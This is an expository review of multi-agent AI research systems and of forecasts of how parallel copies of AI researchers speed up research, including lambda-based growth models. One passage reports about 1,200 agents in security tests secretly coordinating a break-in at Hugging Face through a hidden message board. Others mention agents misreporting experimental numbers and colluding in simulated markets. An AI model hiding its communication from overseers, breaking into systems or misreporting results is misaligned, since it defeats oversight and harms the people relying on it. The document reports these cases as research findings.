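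Wu and Xiao measured how much copying can reduce a group's accuracy, using simple programmed agents instead of language models. When agents judged independently and the group combined their answers, accuracy rose with group size. When agents decided in turn and could follow earlier choices, accuracy levelled off at about 69%, because only about four agents contributed independent information.

These figures match a simple calculation. Suppose each agent has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, and agents start copying once one option is two choices ahead. The group then settles on the right option with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, after about four clues on average. Later agents only copy, so their clues don't improve the group's accuracy, whether it has ten members or a million. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote among 101 independent agents would be right 98% of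 the time.

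## Research systems built from many agents

Agents in research systems search the literature, run experiments, write papers and review one another's work. These systems range from a handful of agents to more than 37,000, but their developers have rarely varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same, so only a few systems show what extra agents added.

### A lead agent and its searchers

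Anthropic's research system, which the company described in June 2025, is an orchestrator with subagents. The lead agent plans how to answer a user's question and saves the plan outside its context window, in case the conversation grows too long. It then starts several subagents, usually three to five, and tells each one what to look for. The subagents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then either starts more subagents or writes the answer. A separate agent adds the citations.

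On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. If this is a relative gain and the highest possible score was 100%, the single agent must have scored below 53%. One question, which was easier to divide than most research questions, asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 stock index. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched for them one by one and failed.

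The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. This suggests that teams did better largely because they used more tokens. A single agent given the same number might still have done worse, because its context window would have filled sooner. Claude models then had context windows of about 200,000 tokens, a fifth the size of those in the current flagships, so the advantage of separate context windows may have shrunk. Kim and colleagues, who tried to equalise token budgets, later found that the best kind of team gained only three percentage points on web browsing.

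More subagents did not always help. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 of them for a simple question. The company then added guidelines to the lead agent's prompt, recommending one agent for finding a single fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

### Roles in a virtual laboratory

Anthropic's searchers all do the same kind of work, but in the Virtual Lab, developed at Stanford University, each agent has a different scientific role. A principal investigator sets the agenda and sums up the discussion, specialists such as an immunologist and a computational biologist contribute ideas, and a critic looks for errors.

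The researchers had these agents design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to new variants of the coronavirus that causes Covid-19. The agents decided to modify existing nanobodies instead of designing new ones, and worked out a series of programs to generate and evaluate candidates. According to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, people contributed only about 1% of the text, although they also did the laboratory work. The review article *The impact of artificial intelligence on biomarker discovery* reports that this work confirmed that candidates bound to emerging variants. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, John Pak, a co-author who leads a protein research group, called the agents' approach "quite creative" but also very reasonable.

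The laboratory results are good evidence that the nanobodies work, but they don't show that the design required a team. Kyle Swanson, who led the study, said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* that assigned roles produce more and better information because they force the system to consider different perspectives. The experiments by Yang and colleagues only partly support this, since personas helped little unless the teams also mixed models. But those experiments used short questions, and a discussion of research strategy may benefit more from personas.

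A finding can also be confirmed in the laboratory without being very original. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento pointed out in a commentary on two other papers about teams of research agents that the hypotheses confirmed in both mostly recombine facts from the literature, such as known drug mechanisms.

### Laboratories that read each other's papers

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, measured how well agents do research when they can build on earlier work. The agents are grouped into "laboratories", small teams with roles such as doctoral student, engineer and professor. Each laboratory reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper, which it uploads to a server that every laboratory can search. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and looked for prompting techniques that improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.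 GPT-4o mini scored 70.2% without these techniques.

One laboratory that consulted five earlier papers from the server for each new one reached 78.2% after 40 papers. Without access to the server, the best scores levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten papers. But the server held only the laboratory's own papers, so the gain of more than four percentage points reflects the value of memory, not of cooperation.

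To test cooperation, Schmidgall and Moor ran three laboratories at once on a shared server:

| Measure | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Total cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |
| Papers needed to reach 76.2% | 23 | 7 |
| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Average accuracy | 77.4% (three further runs) | 78.7% (across laboratories) |

The scale of the published chart suggests that the seven papers are a count per laboratory. If so, the three laboratories had written about 21 papers in total, nearly as many as the single laboratory needed, and they reached 76.2% about three times as fast for a similar total effort. That corresponds to a parallelization exponent of about 1. This is one early milestone in one run, so luck could have played a large part.

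The later gains were much smaller. Tripling the number of papers raised the average by 1.3 points, which is six or seven problems out of 500. Part of that gain could come from selection, because the laboratories scored every technique on the same 500 problems. The best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, even if the techniques are equally good. Laboratories also sometimes tested similar ideas before they could read each other's papers.

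Selection doesn't explain the whole improvement over GPT-4o mini's original score. The single laboratory's best technique also raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro from 63.1% to 70.8%, and on medical licensing questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. The technique generates several lines of reasoning and combines them according to their confidence, so it closely resembles self-consistency and needs more computation per question. Schmidgall and Moor describe the better discoveries as mostly variations on existing methods.

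Schmidgall and Moor had to check the agents' code and output by hand before reporting an accuracy. Some of the agents' papers reported numbers that did not match the experiments, and some programs printed random accuracies because a repair step had deleted the code that did the real work. A hundred laboratories would have produced far more papers than the two researchers could check by hand.

### Sharing discoveries during the search

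Agents can also share discoveries before they have finished a paper. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without assigned roles exchange findings through a shared folder. They compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of independent agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires solving unfamiliar problems, a team of *k* agents did as well as 4*k* independent ones, and the advantage grew with team size.

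This growth matters more for forecasts than the factor of four because it means that communication also slows the decline in returns. If every team performed like an independent group four times its size, communication would improve performance, but returns would diminish in the same way as for independent attempts. The highest success rate that Park and colleagues chart is 8%, so the teams were still far from solving the benchmark.

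They also tested teams of four on two optimisation problems that resemble research:

| Task | Best of four independent agents | Four communicating agents | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing irregular shapes (higher is better) | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Compressing a program that recognises handwritten digits (smaller is better) | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

These teams did much better than those in most debate experiments, probably because their agents had more useful information to share. An agent that has spent hours on a packing problem can pass on a partial solution or warn others about an approach that failed. Each attempt also gets a score, so other agents can tell whether a discovery is worth copying. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when the computing budget is small or when there is no clear measure of progress, as is common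 in research.

The Station, another system without a central coordinator, has produced new mathematics with very few agents. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) tested it on 12 construction problems and two case studies. Its agents chose their own directions, ran experiments and wrote papers for one another. Their results on five problems were new to the literature, including an improved lower bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős and new ways for 604 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions. They also proved theorems that explain why some of their constructions work.

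According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, a Station starts with six agents, which run on models from three companies. When one leaves, a new agent on the same model replaces it and can inherit its private notes. Newcomers spend their first 20 time steps without access to the other agents or their shared papers, which gives them time to develop their own ideas. The Station's results show that a small group can keep making discoveries if it keeps good records, but they don't measure the effect of adding more agents, because the number stays at six.

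### A society of 936 AI scientists

The largest test of an open research community so far ran for twelve weeks and involved 936 agents. Its preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, appeared on 19 November 2026 and is by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*, in the newsletter *The Hallway Track*). Maier (2026) describes the study in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. It started with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. Each had human operators, who supplied hardware, budgets and topics but were not allowed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents shared a server for their papers and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

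Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code. Agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved output files reproduced every claim they tested. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected a claim of their own before publishing it. Negative results were also common, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

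Checking worked much less well when agents read only the text of a paper. One laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In a test, its text-only referees noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their criticism was little help in telling whether a paper still had the flaw. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, but someone had to run the code to find out which.

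Agents also had trouble interpreting correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. In one case, agents mistook thousands of error messages from an overloaded service for a "collapse" of self-improvement. Extra reviewers may not catch such mistakes, because many of the agents ran on the same model families and had the same blind spots.

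### Originality in the agents' society

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the study found agents did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts. Both claims need qualification.

The finding about rigour comes from a comparison of 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models rated both on a ten-point scale without knowing who had written them. The agents' studies scored two points higher on experimental rigour and 0.4 points lower on novelty. According to Maier, however, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings are also uncertain because the Gemini models judged only the text, and in another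 part of the study all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a simple test with scrambled words.

The finding about new concepts comes mainly from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. This was the agents' largest line of research:

| Share of papers that | Agents (125 studies) | People (166 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
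| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and did not propose a solution. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, while the agents' studies had not gone through a comparable selection. The small gap in novelty between the agents' studies and ordinary human preprints suggests that selection explains part of the difference. Selection probably can't explain all of it, since Maier reports that when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

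The agents also seldom built long lines of work on one another's results. Their citation chains, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on, were no deeper than random citation would produce. Adding agents to such a community can produce more studies, but those studies seldom build on one another. In the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, the shared plan made each finished lemma useful to a later step.

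In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores also tended to converge on an early leading approach instead of exploring others. Sharing had helped the teams in Park and colleagues' work, perhaps because their best early solutions were good starting points for further improvement. If the leading approach can't be improved much, converging on it wastes most of the extra agents' work. The Station isolates new agents for a period, which may reduce this risk.

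Larger groups will also gain less if their agents think of the same ideas. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, analysed how 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that don't reason before answering converged on a narrow range of ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. No model proposed null hypotheses unprompted, although people did so more freely. Copies of newer models may therefore duplicate one another's ideas less than older experiments suggest, but they still miss some of the same possibilities.

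### Whether output per agent changed

The 936 agents wrote 936 studies, an average of one each. This average probably reflects how the project was organised rather than how much an agent could do, so we can't use it to judge whether agents became more or less productive as the community grew. Comparing the number of studies and the amount of computation across the three stages would be more useful.

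The first laboratory's papers were rated higher in quality than those of the laboratories that joined later. This decline may have come from differences between the laboratories rather than from the size of the community. The new laboratories had their own operators, topics and budgets, and not all of them used the first laboratory's replication procedure. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about what a large community does well and badly than about how performance changes as agents are added.

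### Thousands of agents on separate data

Some projects use even more agents but need little cooperation between them, because each agent has its own piece of data. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, published in October 2026, describes one such project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research. The data came from an experiment that disrupted disease-related genes in mouse brains and recorded the effects in individual cells. The full atlas of these effects covers 1,947 gene disruptions and more than 7.7 million cells.

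According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 agents connected these results with the scientific literature in 32 minutes. Torres (2026) explains in *No. 032* of the same newsletter that each agent analysed one part of the atlas. If all the agents were busy the whole time, they did about 1,040 hours of work, or 43 days for one agent. The researchers estimated that a person would need several months to a year, but they based this on assumed reading times and did not time anyone.

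Experts also compared the team's reports with those of a single agent, without knowing which was which. In 60 judgments on 20 pairs of reports, they preferred the team's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. With the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. Because the single agent read far less, the comparison can't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it.

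The experts' preferences also don't show that the biological explanations are right. One of the team's hypotheses links the gene *Dctn1* to cholesterol production and possibly to the loss of nerve cells. The researchers said it still needs to be tested in experiments. The project's laboratory work was done before the agents were used, in the experiment that produced the atlas.

*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor to the Virtual Lab that used more than 37,000 agents. A Chief Scientific Officer agent delegates questions to specialists and combines their findings. Most of the agents only extracted the outcomes of clinical trials in a standard form, covering 55,984 trials, or about one and a half per agent. The system then linked these outcomes to data on the genes the drugs target.

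In the system's analysis, drugs aimed at genes active in specific cell types were 40% more likely to move from phase 1 to phase 2 trials and 48% more likely to reach the market. They also had 32% lower rates of adverse events. These are associations in past trials, so they don't prove that targeting such genes makes a drug succeed. Zhang and colleagues also used the system to evaluate a lung cancer target and to suggest why a trial for a bowel disease had failed. They report all three as computational analyses, without new laboratory experiments.

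When agents can read separate pieces of data without waiting for one another, speed can grow almost in proportion to the number of agents, giving a parallelization exponent close to 1. This holds only until every piece of data has its own agent. After that, extra agents can only repeat or check the others' work. Combining the findings and testing the best leads also take time, and adding more agents to read the data does not shorten either step.

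Giving each piece to a single agent also has a drawback, because nobody sees how another agent would have analysed it. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, 30 agents each planned an analysis of the same study of gene activity in bacteria. Ten ran on Claude Opus 5.5, ten on GPT-6 Astra and ten on Gemini 3.8 Flash. They proposed 18 different procedures, and 29 of the 30 plans differed from the published one. If agents make such choices separately for each gene or trial, some of the differences they find may come from the analysis rather than the biology. A fixed procedure would prevent this, and assigning several agents to a sample of the pieces would show how serious the problem is.

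### Institutions for populations of research agents

Open-ended research has no ready-made list of tasks to assign, so a large group of agents needs a way to decide which questions deserve computing time and which results to believe. People can't easily make these decisions themselves. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic and told them to make correct, useful progress without stopping. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review it all.

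Some developers use a central planner, but Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) argue in *AutoScientists* that systems with a planner and fixed objectives struggle to keep several lines of research going. They propose teams that organise themselves. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) propose copying the institutions of human science instead. They argue that large groups of agents will organise themselves anyway, and not always as their developers would like. Their example is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests set up a hidden message board and coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Within days, the agents had divided up the work, and one was assigning many of the tasks.

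In the proposed society, permanent agents called principal investigators belong to laboratories and compete for computing time. Funding works as follows:

1. A person called the mayor publishes a call for proposals, with a topic, a budget and a deadline.
2. Each principal investigator in the invited laboratories writes a proposal or explains why the work is not worth doing.
3. Three judge agents score every proposal separately. One assesses the method, another the value for money, and the third whether the idea is a bold bet worth taking.
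4. The best proposals receive computing time, and each successful investigator directs a group of about a hundred agents.

The mayor controls the total budget but never assigns work. Some investigators have instructions to avoid popular approaches, and others have instructions to extend promising ones. Sceptics have instructions to replicate or refute results. The laboratories present their findings at periodic conferences, and the gaps between them are meant to keep everyone from adopting the same approach too early. This is another response to the crowding in the society of 936 agents.

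Asaria and colleagues have built such a society, in which about ten thousand agents in total have done research, though fewer may have worked at any one time. The laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen became projects. The first call for proposals was limited to ways of improving pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Several laboratories studied growth, which means building a large model from a smaller trained one. One found a small gain but could not say whether the compute used to train the small model should count against it.

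A laboratory that had not been involved then proposed repeating the test with that computation included, and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computation. The gap between the methods was nearly a hundred times the variation among its three runs without growth, so random variation is unlikely to explain it. But several other laboratories tested the same claim and did not all agree, and nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers.

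Asaria and colleagues suggest that a planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting was the problem, while their society only had to fund the proposal that pointed it out. This is plausible, but a planner that read the first laboratory's paper might have ordered the same test. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared their society with a planner or an unorganised group using the same amount of computation. The closest evidence they cite is an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents on the same budget. They also cite a test outside science, in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion in simulated markets from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while instructions not to collude brought no reliable improvement.

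The society has already run into problems that could reduce its returns as it grows. Because agents can write proposals with little effort, one small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred, and the judges have to score them all. Many may be redundant, since Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. The agents also share computers, and in one project an agent mistook another laboratory's running experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. Mistakes like this undermine replication, because two laboratories can appear to confirm a finding when both are reporting the same experiment.

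In MoltJournal, another system Torres describes, agents earn the right to publish by writing adequate reviews, so the supply of reviews grows with the number of papers. MoltJournal draws reviewers from different model families where possible, which could reduce the number of errors that all the reviewers miss.

Asaria and colleagues plan to compare their society with a planner and an unorganised group, giving all three the same calls and computing budget. This would show which organisation works best at one size. To measure how performance changes with the number of agents, they would have to repeat the comparison with several budgets, for example by doubling the pool while keeping the calls, models and judges the same.

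## What forecasts assume about many copies of an AI researcher

Many forecasts of AI progress include a point at which AI can do the work of a human AI researcher and a company can run thousands or millions of copies. Research would then have far more labour, but it is uncertain how much faster it would go. The economist Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that researchers have barely studied this question. Forecasters therefore have to assume an answer, usually as a value for the parallelization exponent λ.

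### From copies to research labour

*N* copies count as *N*^λ units of labour, so a thousandfold increase in copies multiplies labour by only about 32 at λ = 0.5 and about eight at λ = 0.3. Economists call the shortfall "stepping on toes", because people who work at the same time duplicate or obstruct one another's work.

A power law never levels off, unlike the effective team size of agents that share mistakes. The last column applies the effective-size formula with a correlation of 0.2, which gives a ceiling of five:

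| Copies | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | Hard ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 5.0 |

With ten copies, the ceiling model gives more labour than either power law. Going from 100 copies to 100,000, however, adds only 4% under the ceiling model, while the power law with λ = 0.5 multiplies labour by 32. A good result from a small team is therefore weak evidence of how a large team would perform.

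The exponent λ applies to the number of copies, not their speed. At λ = 0.5, ten copies at normal speed count as 3.2 units of labour, while one copy that thinks ten times as fast counts as ten.

### What the assumptions rest on

In a simple growth model, λ works against a second exponent, β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI algorithms, *L* is the number of researchers and *k* is a constant. Suppose AI does all the research, and better algorithms let a company run proportionally more copies on the same chips. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion.

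Past growth rates can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If the number of researchers doubled each year while algorithm quality quadrupled each year, the ratio would be 2. Both λ = 1 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.15 fit that ratio. Both pairs imply an explosion, but at very different speeds. Each doubling of quality raises the growth rate by 41% with the first pair and by 11% with the second. A sudden thousandfold increase in copies multiplies the growth rate by 1,000 with the first pair and by eight with the second.

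Tom Davidson and Houlden, in a 2025 forecast for the research organisation Forethought, looked mainly at this kind of historical evidence. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they judged whether an explosion would happen based on how much more efficient AI systems had become at reaching the same performance. Human researchers produced nearly all of that progress, so it doesn't measure how well copies of an AI work together.

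The AI Futures Model uses λ = 0.5 for coding, which means it takes the square root of any increase in parallel labour. Four times as many coders therefore speed up the work as much as the original coders working twice as fast. The model bases its estimates of how quickly a company can run experiments on judgments about human researchers, such as what they could do with ten times the computing power or unlimited labour. AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

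Progress in this model could still be rapid with a low λ, because the fastest scenarios usually depend on improvements in research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Extra coding labour matters less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year is 26%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also includes a constant for diminishing returns to labour, with separate constants for computing power and for the difficulty of further improvements.

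The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ from agents instead. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used half as many tokens as the lone agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. This twofold speedup corresponds to λ = 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. Ord found that using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between 0.48 and 0.70.

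This range starts near the AI Futures Project's value and extends well above it. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. If the same relationship held for a thousandfold increase in agents, that increase would be worth as much as having one agent do 27 to 125 times as much work. But the relationship was measured in small teams and may not continue that far.

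### Naam's case against large swarms

The futurist Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that forecasts greatly overestimate what extra agents add. Naam accepts that extra agents add speed by solving many problems at once, but thinks they add much less intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments Naam reviews, gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam compares the curves from these experiments with those forecasters assume, first for up to 100 agents and then extrapolated to a billion. At a billion agents, the forecasts are higher by orders of magnitude.

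From this, Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing up those problems. Naam also says there is less experimental evidence than one would like, and promises to revise the conclusion as more arrives.

Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If every extra token came from an extra copy, and experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1. Neither condition is likely to hold, because models can also use more tokens by reasoning for longer, and better planning could make each experiment more informative. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available. The figures are good evidence that measuring progress by token use overstates it, but they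 do not measure the value of additional agents.

### Why accuracy curves do not give λ

Naam's argument fits the experiments on voting and debate, where accuracy often levelled off after a few agents. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while research labour in the forecasts has no upper limit. In Naam's billion-agent chart, the unit for each curve is that curve's gain from one agent to ten. Suppose one agent answers 60% of questions correctly and ten agents answer 75%. One unit is then 15 percentage points, so a perfect score would be only 2.7 units above the one-agent score. A labour curve with λ = 0.5 reaches 4.2 units at 100 agents and about 14,600 at a billion. Any accuracy curve would end far below it on the chart, however useful the extra agents were.

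Calculating λ from these scores also requires knowing how much work a single agent would need to reach 75%. If it needed four times as many tokens as before, the ten agents would be equivalent to four and λ would be 0.6, but if it needed only 1.5 times as many, λ would be 0.18. Both values are consistent with the same two accuracy scores. Ord's comparison avoids this problem because it converts performance into a single agent's tokens.

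Agents answering a short question also all work on the same problem, whereas AI researchers can work on different ones. If a hundred copies each solve a different problem, they produce a hundred times as many solutions as one copy, even if having them all vote on a single problem would add nothing. Naam counts this as speed, but forecasts use λ to predict how fast research goes, so speed matters as long as the separate improvements can be combined. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI progress comes from many improvements that agents can find separately or from a few difficult ideas.

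Accuracy curves also describe particular models and ways of coordinating them. Cursor's agents, for example, got very different results on the same database project after the company changed how they worked together. A curve measured with an older model or method may underestimate how much its successors gain from adding agents. It could also overestimate the gain if better models do well enough alone that a team has less to improve.

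### The case that large groups will matter

The most impressive evidence for large groups comes from mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The news site VentureBeat reported that there were 10,000 agents. The problem is a much harder test than exam questions, and the result shows that a very large group can be part of a breakthrough, but without runs using fewer agents, we can't tell how much the group's size contributed. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI could not rule out some benefit from a researcher's private data in its coding tool.

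The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics. In an essay quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Patel argues that both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas, and that models can practise thousands of times in both because a computer can check the results. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed, an advantage that remains even if λ is low. However, thinking faster does not shorten a training run that takes a week. Patel also accepts, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

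Another argument is that agents will get better at organising themselves. Mollick had expected that people would have to organise groups of agents carefully, much as they would build a company, and that working out how would take time. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) considers that expectation a mistake, because AI turned out to be able to learn how to organise work too. If so, λ could rise without help from human designers. Mollick is judging a trend and does not estimate how high λ could go.

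James Evans and colleagues go further in an essay in *Science*, arguing that human intelligence is already collective and that the next great advance will come from how agents are organised. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) replies that groups also produce collective stupidity. The debate experiments support this objection, since agents often abandoned correct answers to join a majority. Organisation can make a group perform better or worse than its members, so the comparison with human society does not determine the value of λ.

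### A ceiling that can rise

Trammell rejects the assumption in standard growth models that enough researchers can advance technology arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. There is a limit to how many researchers can contribute at any moment, but better tools can raise it. For instance, a simulator can let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and counts Anthropic's agent teams as an example.

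Effective research input is then the smaller of two quantities, the available researchers and the number that current tools can keep usefully busy. If a company has a million copies but can coordinate only 10,000, the rest add nothing until its tools improve. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast that limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, the conventional forecast holds.
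- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster without accelerating indefinitely.

Two things keep the limit finite. The first is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates swarms of agents on tasks with such chains. If a project needs 1,000 days of work and its critical path takes 50 days, adding agents can speed it up at most twentyfold. More chips can run more experiments at once, but only something like a faster chip shortens each experiment.

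The second is coordination, including the tendency of copies to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies of an AI also have advantages over people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Replacing human researchers could therefore raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Trammell also expects developers will eventually be able to make groups of agents more varied than human teams.

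### An experiment that would measure it

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed period. The period is fixed because ideas get harder to find as a project advances. If a large group ran for longer, its progress could slow because the remaining problems were harder, not because it had more agents.

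To calculate λ, researchers would have to measure each group's progress by how much work one agent needs to get equally far. If ten agents achieve in one day what one agent achieves in four, they are worth four units of labour, and λ is about 0.6. Doubling the group repeatedly, with the same model and the same allowance for each agent, would show whether λ stays constant or falls as the group approaches a limit. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools change the limit.

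Experiments need to account separately for the computing power available for training runs. If it grows with the number of agents, the experiment measures how well they divide the work, but if it stays fixed, the agents may be waiting for chips. Fixed computing power is closer to what a company would face if it suddenly had many more AI researchers but no more hardware, so a forecaster would need both results.

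Chai scores each simulated run by the share of steps finished and by the best result found. The choice of score matters because a group can finish many more steps without finding a better result. For a problem like NanoGPT, the best result is more relevant, because one efficient training method is more useful than many poor ones.

### What laboratories report about their own speed

AI companies use agents in their own research, so their records could in principle provide some of this evidence. According to Naam, OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. Naam also cites a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI had been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. AI may be doing a growing share of the work without raising that pace, because the remaining problems may be getting harder.

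METR, which evaluates AI models, found signs of an actual acceleration at Anthropic. In a November 2026 report quoted by Smith, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because it used Anthropic's internal measure of capability and data that are not public.

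Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated AI research. It found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A measured trend in capability is better evidence than staff impressions, but the 80% share is still a guess.

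None of these statements gives a value for λ. Estimating it would require knowing how many agents worked in each period and how fast their research progressed, then adjusting for changes in the models, chips and human staff.
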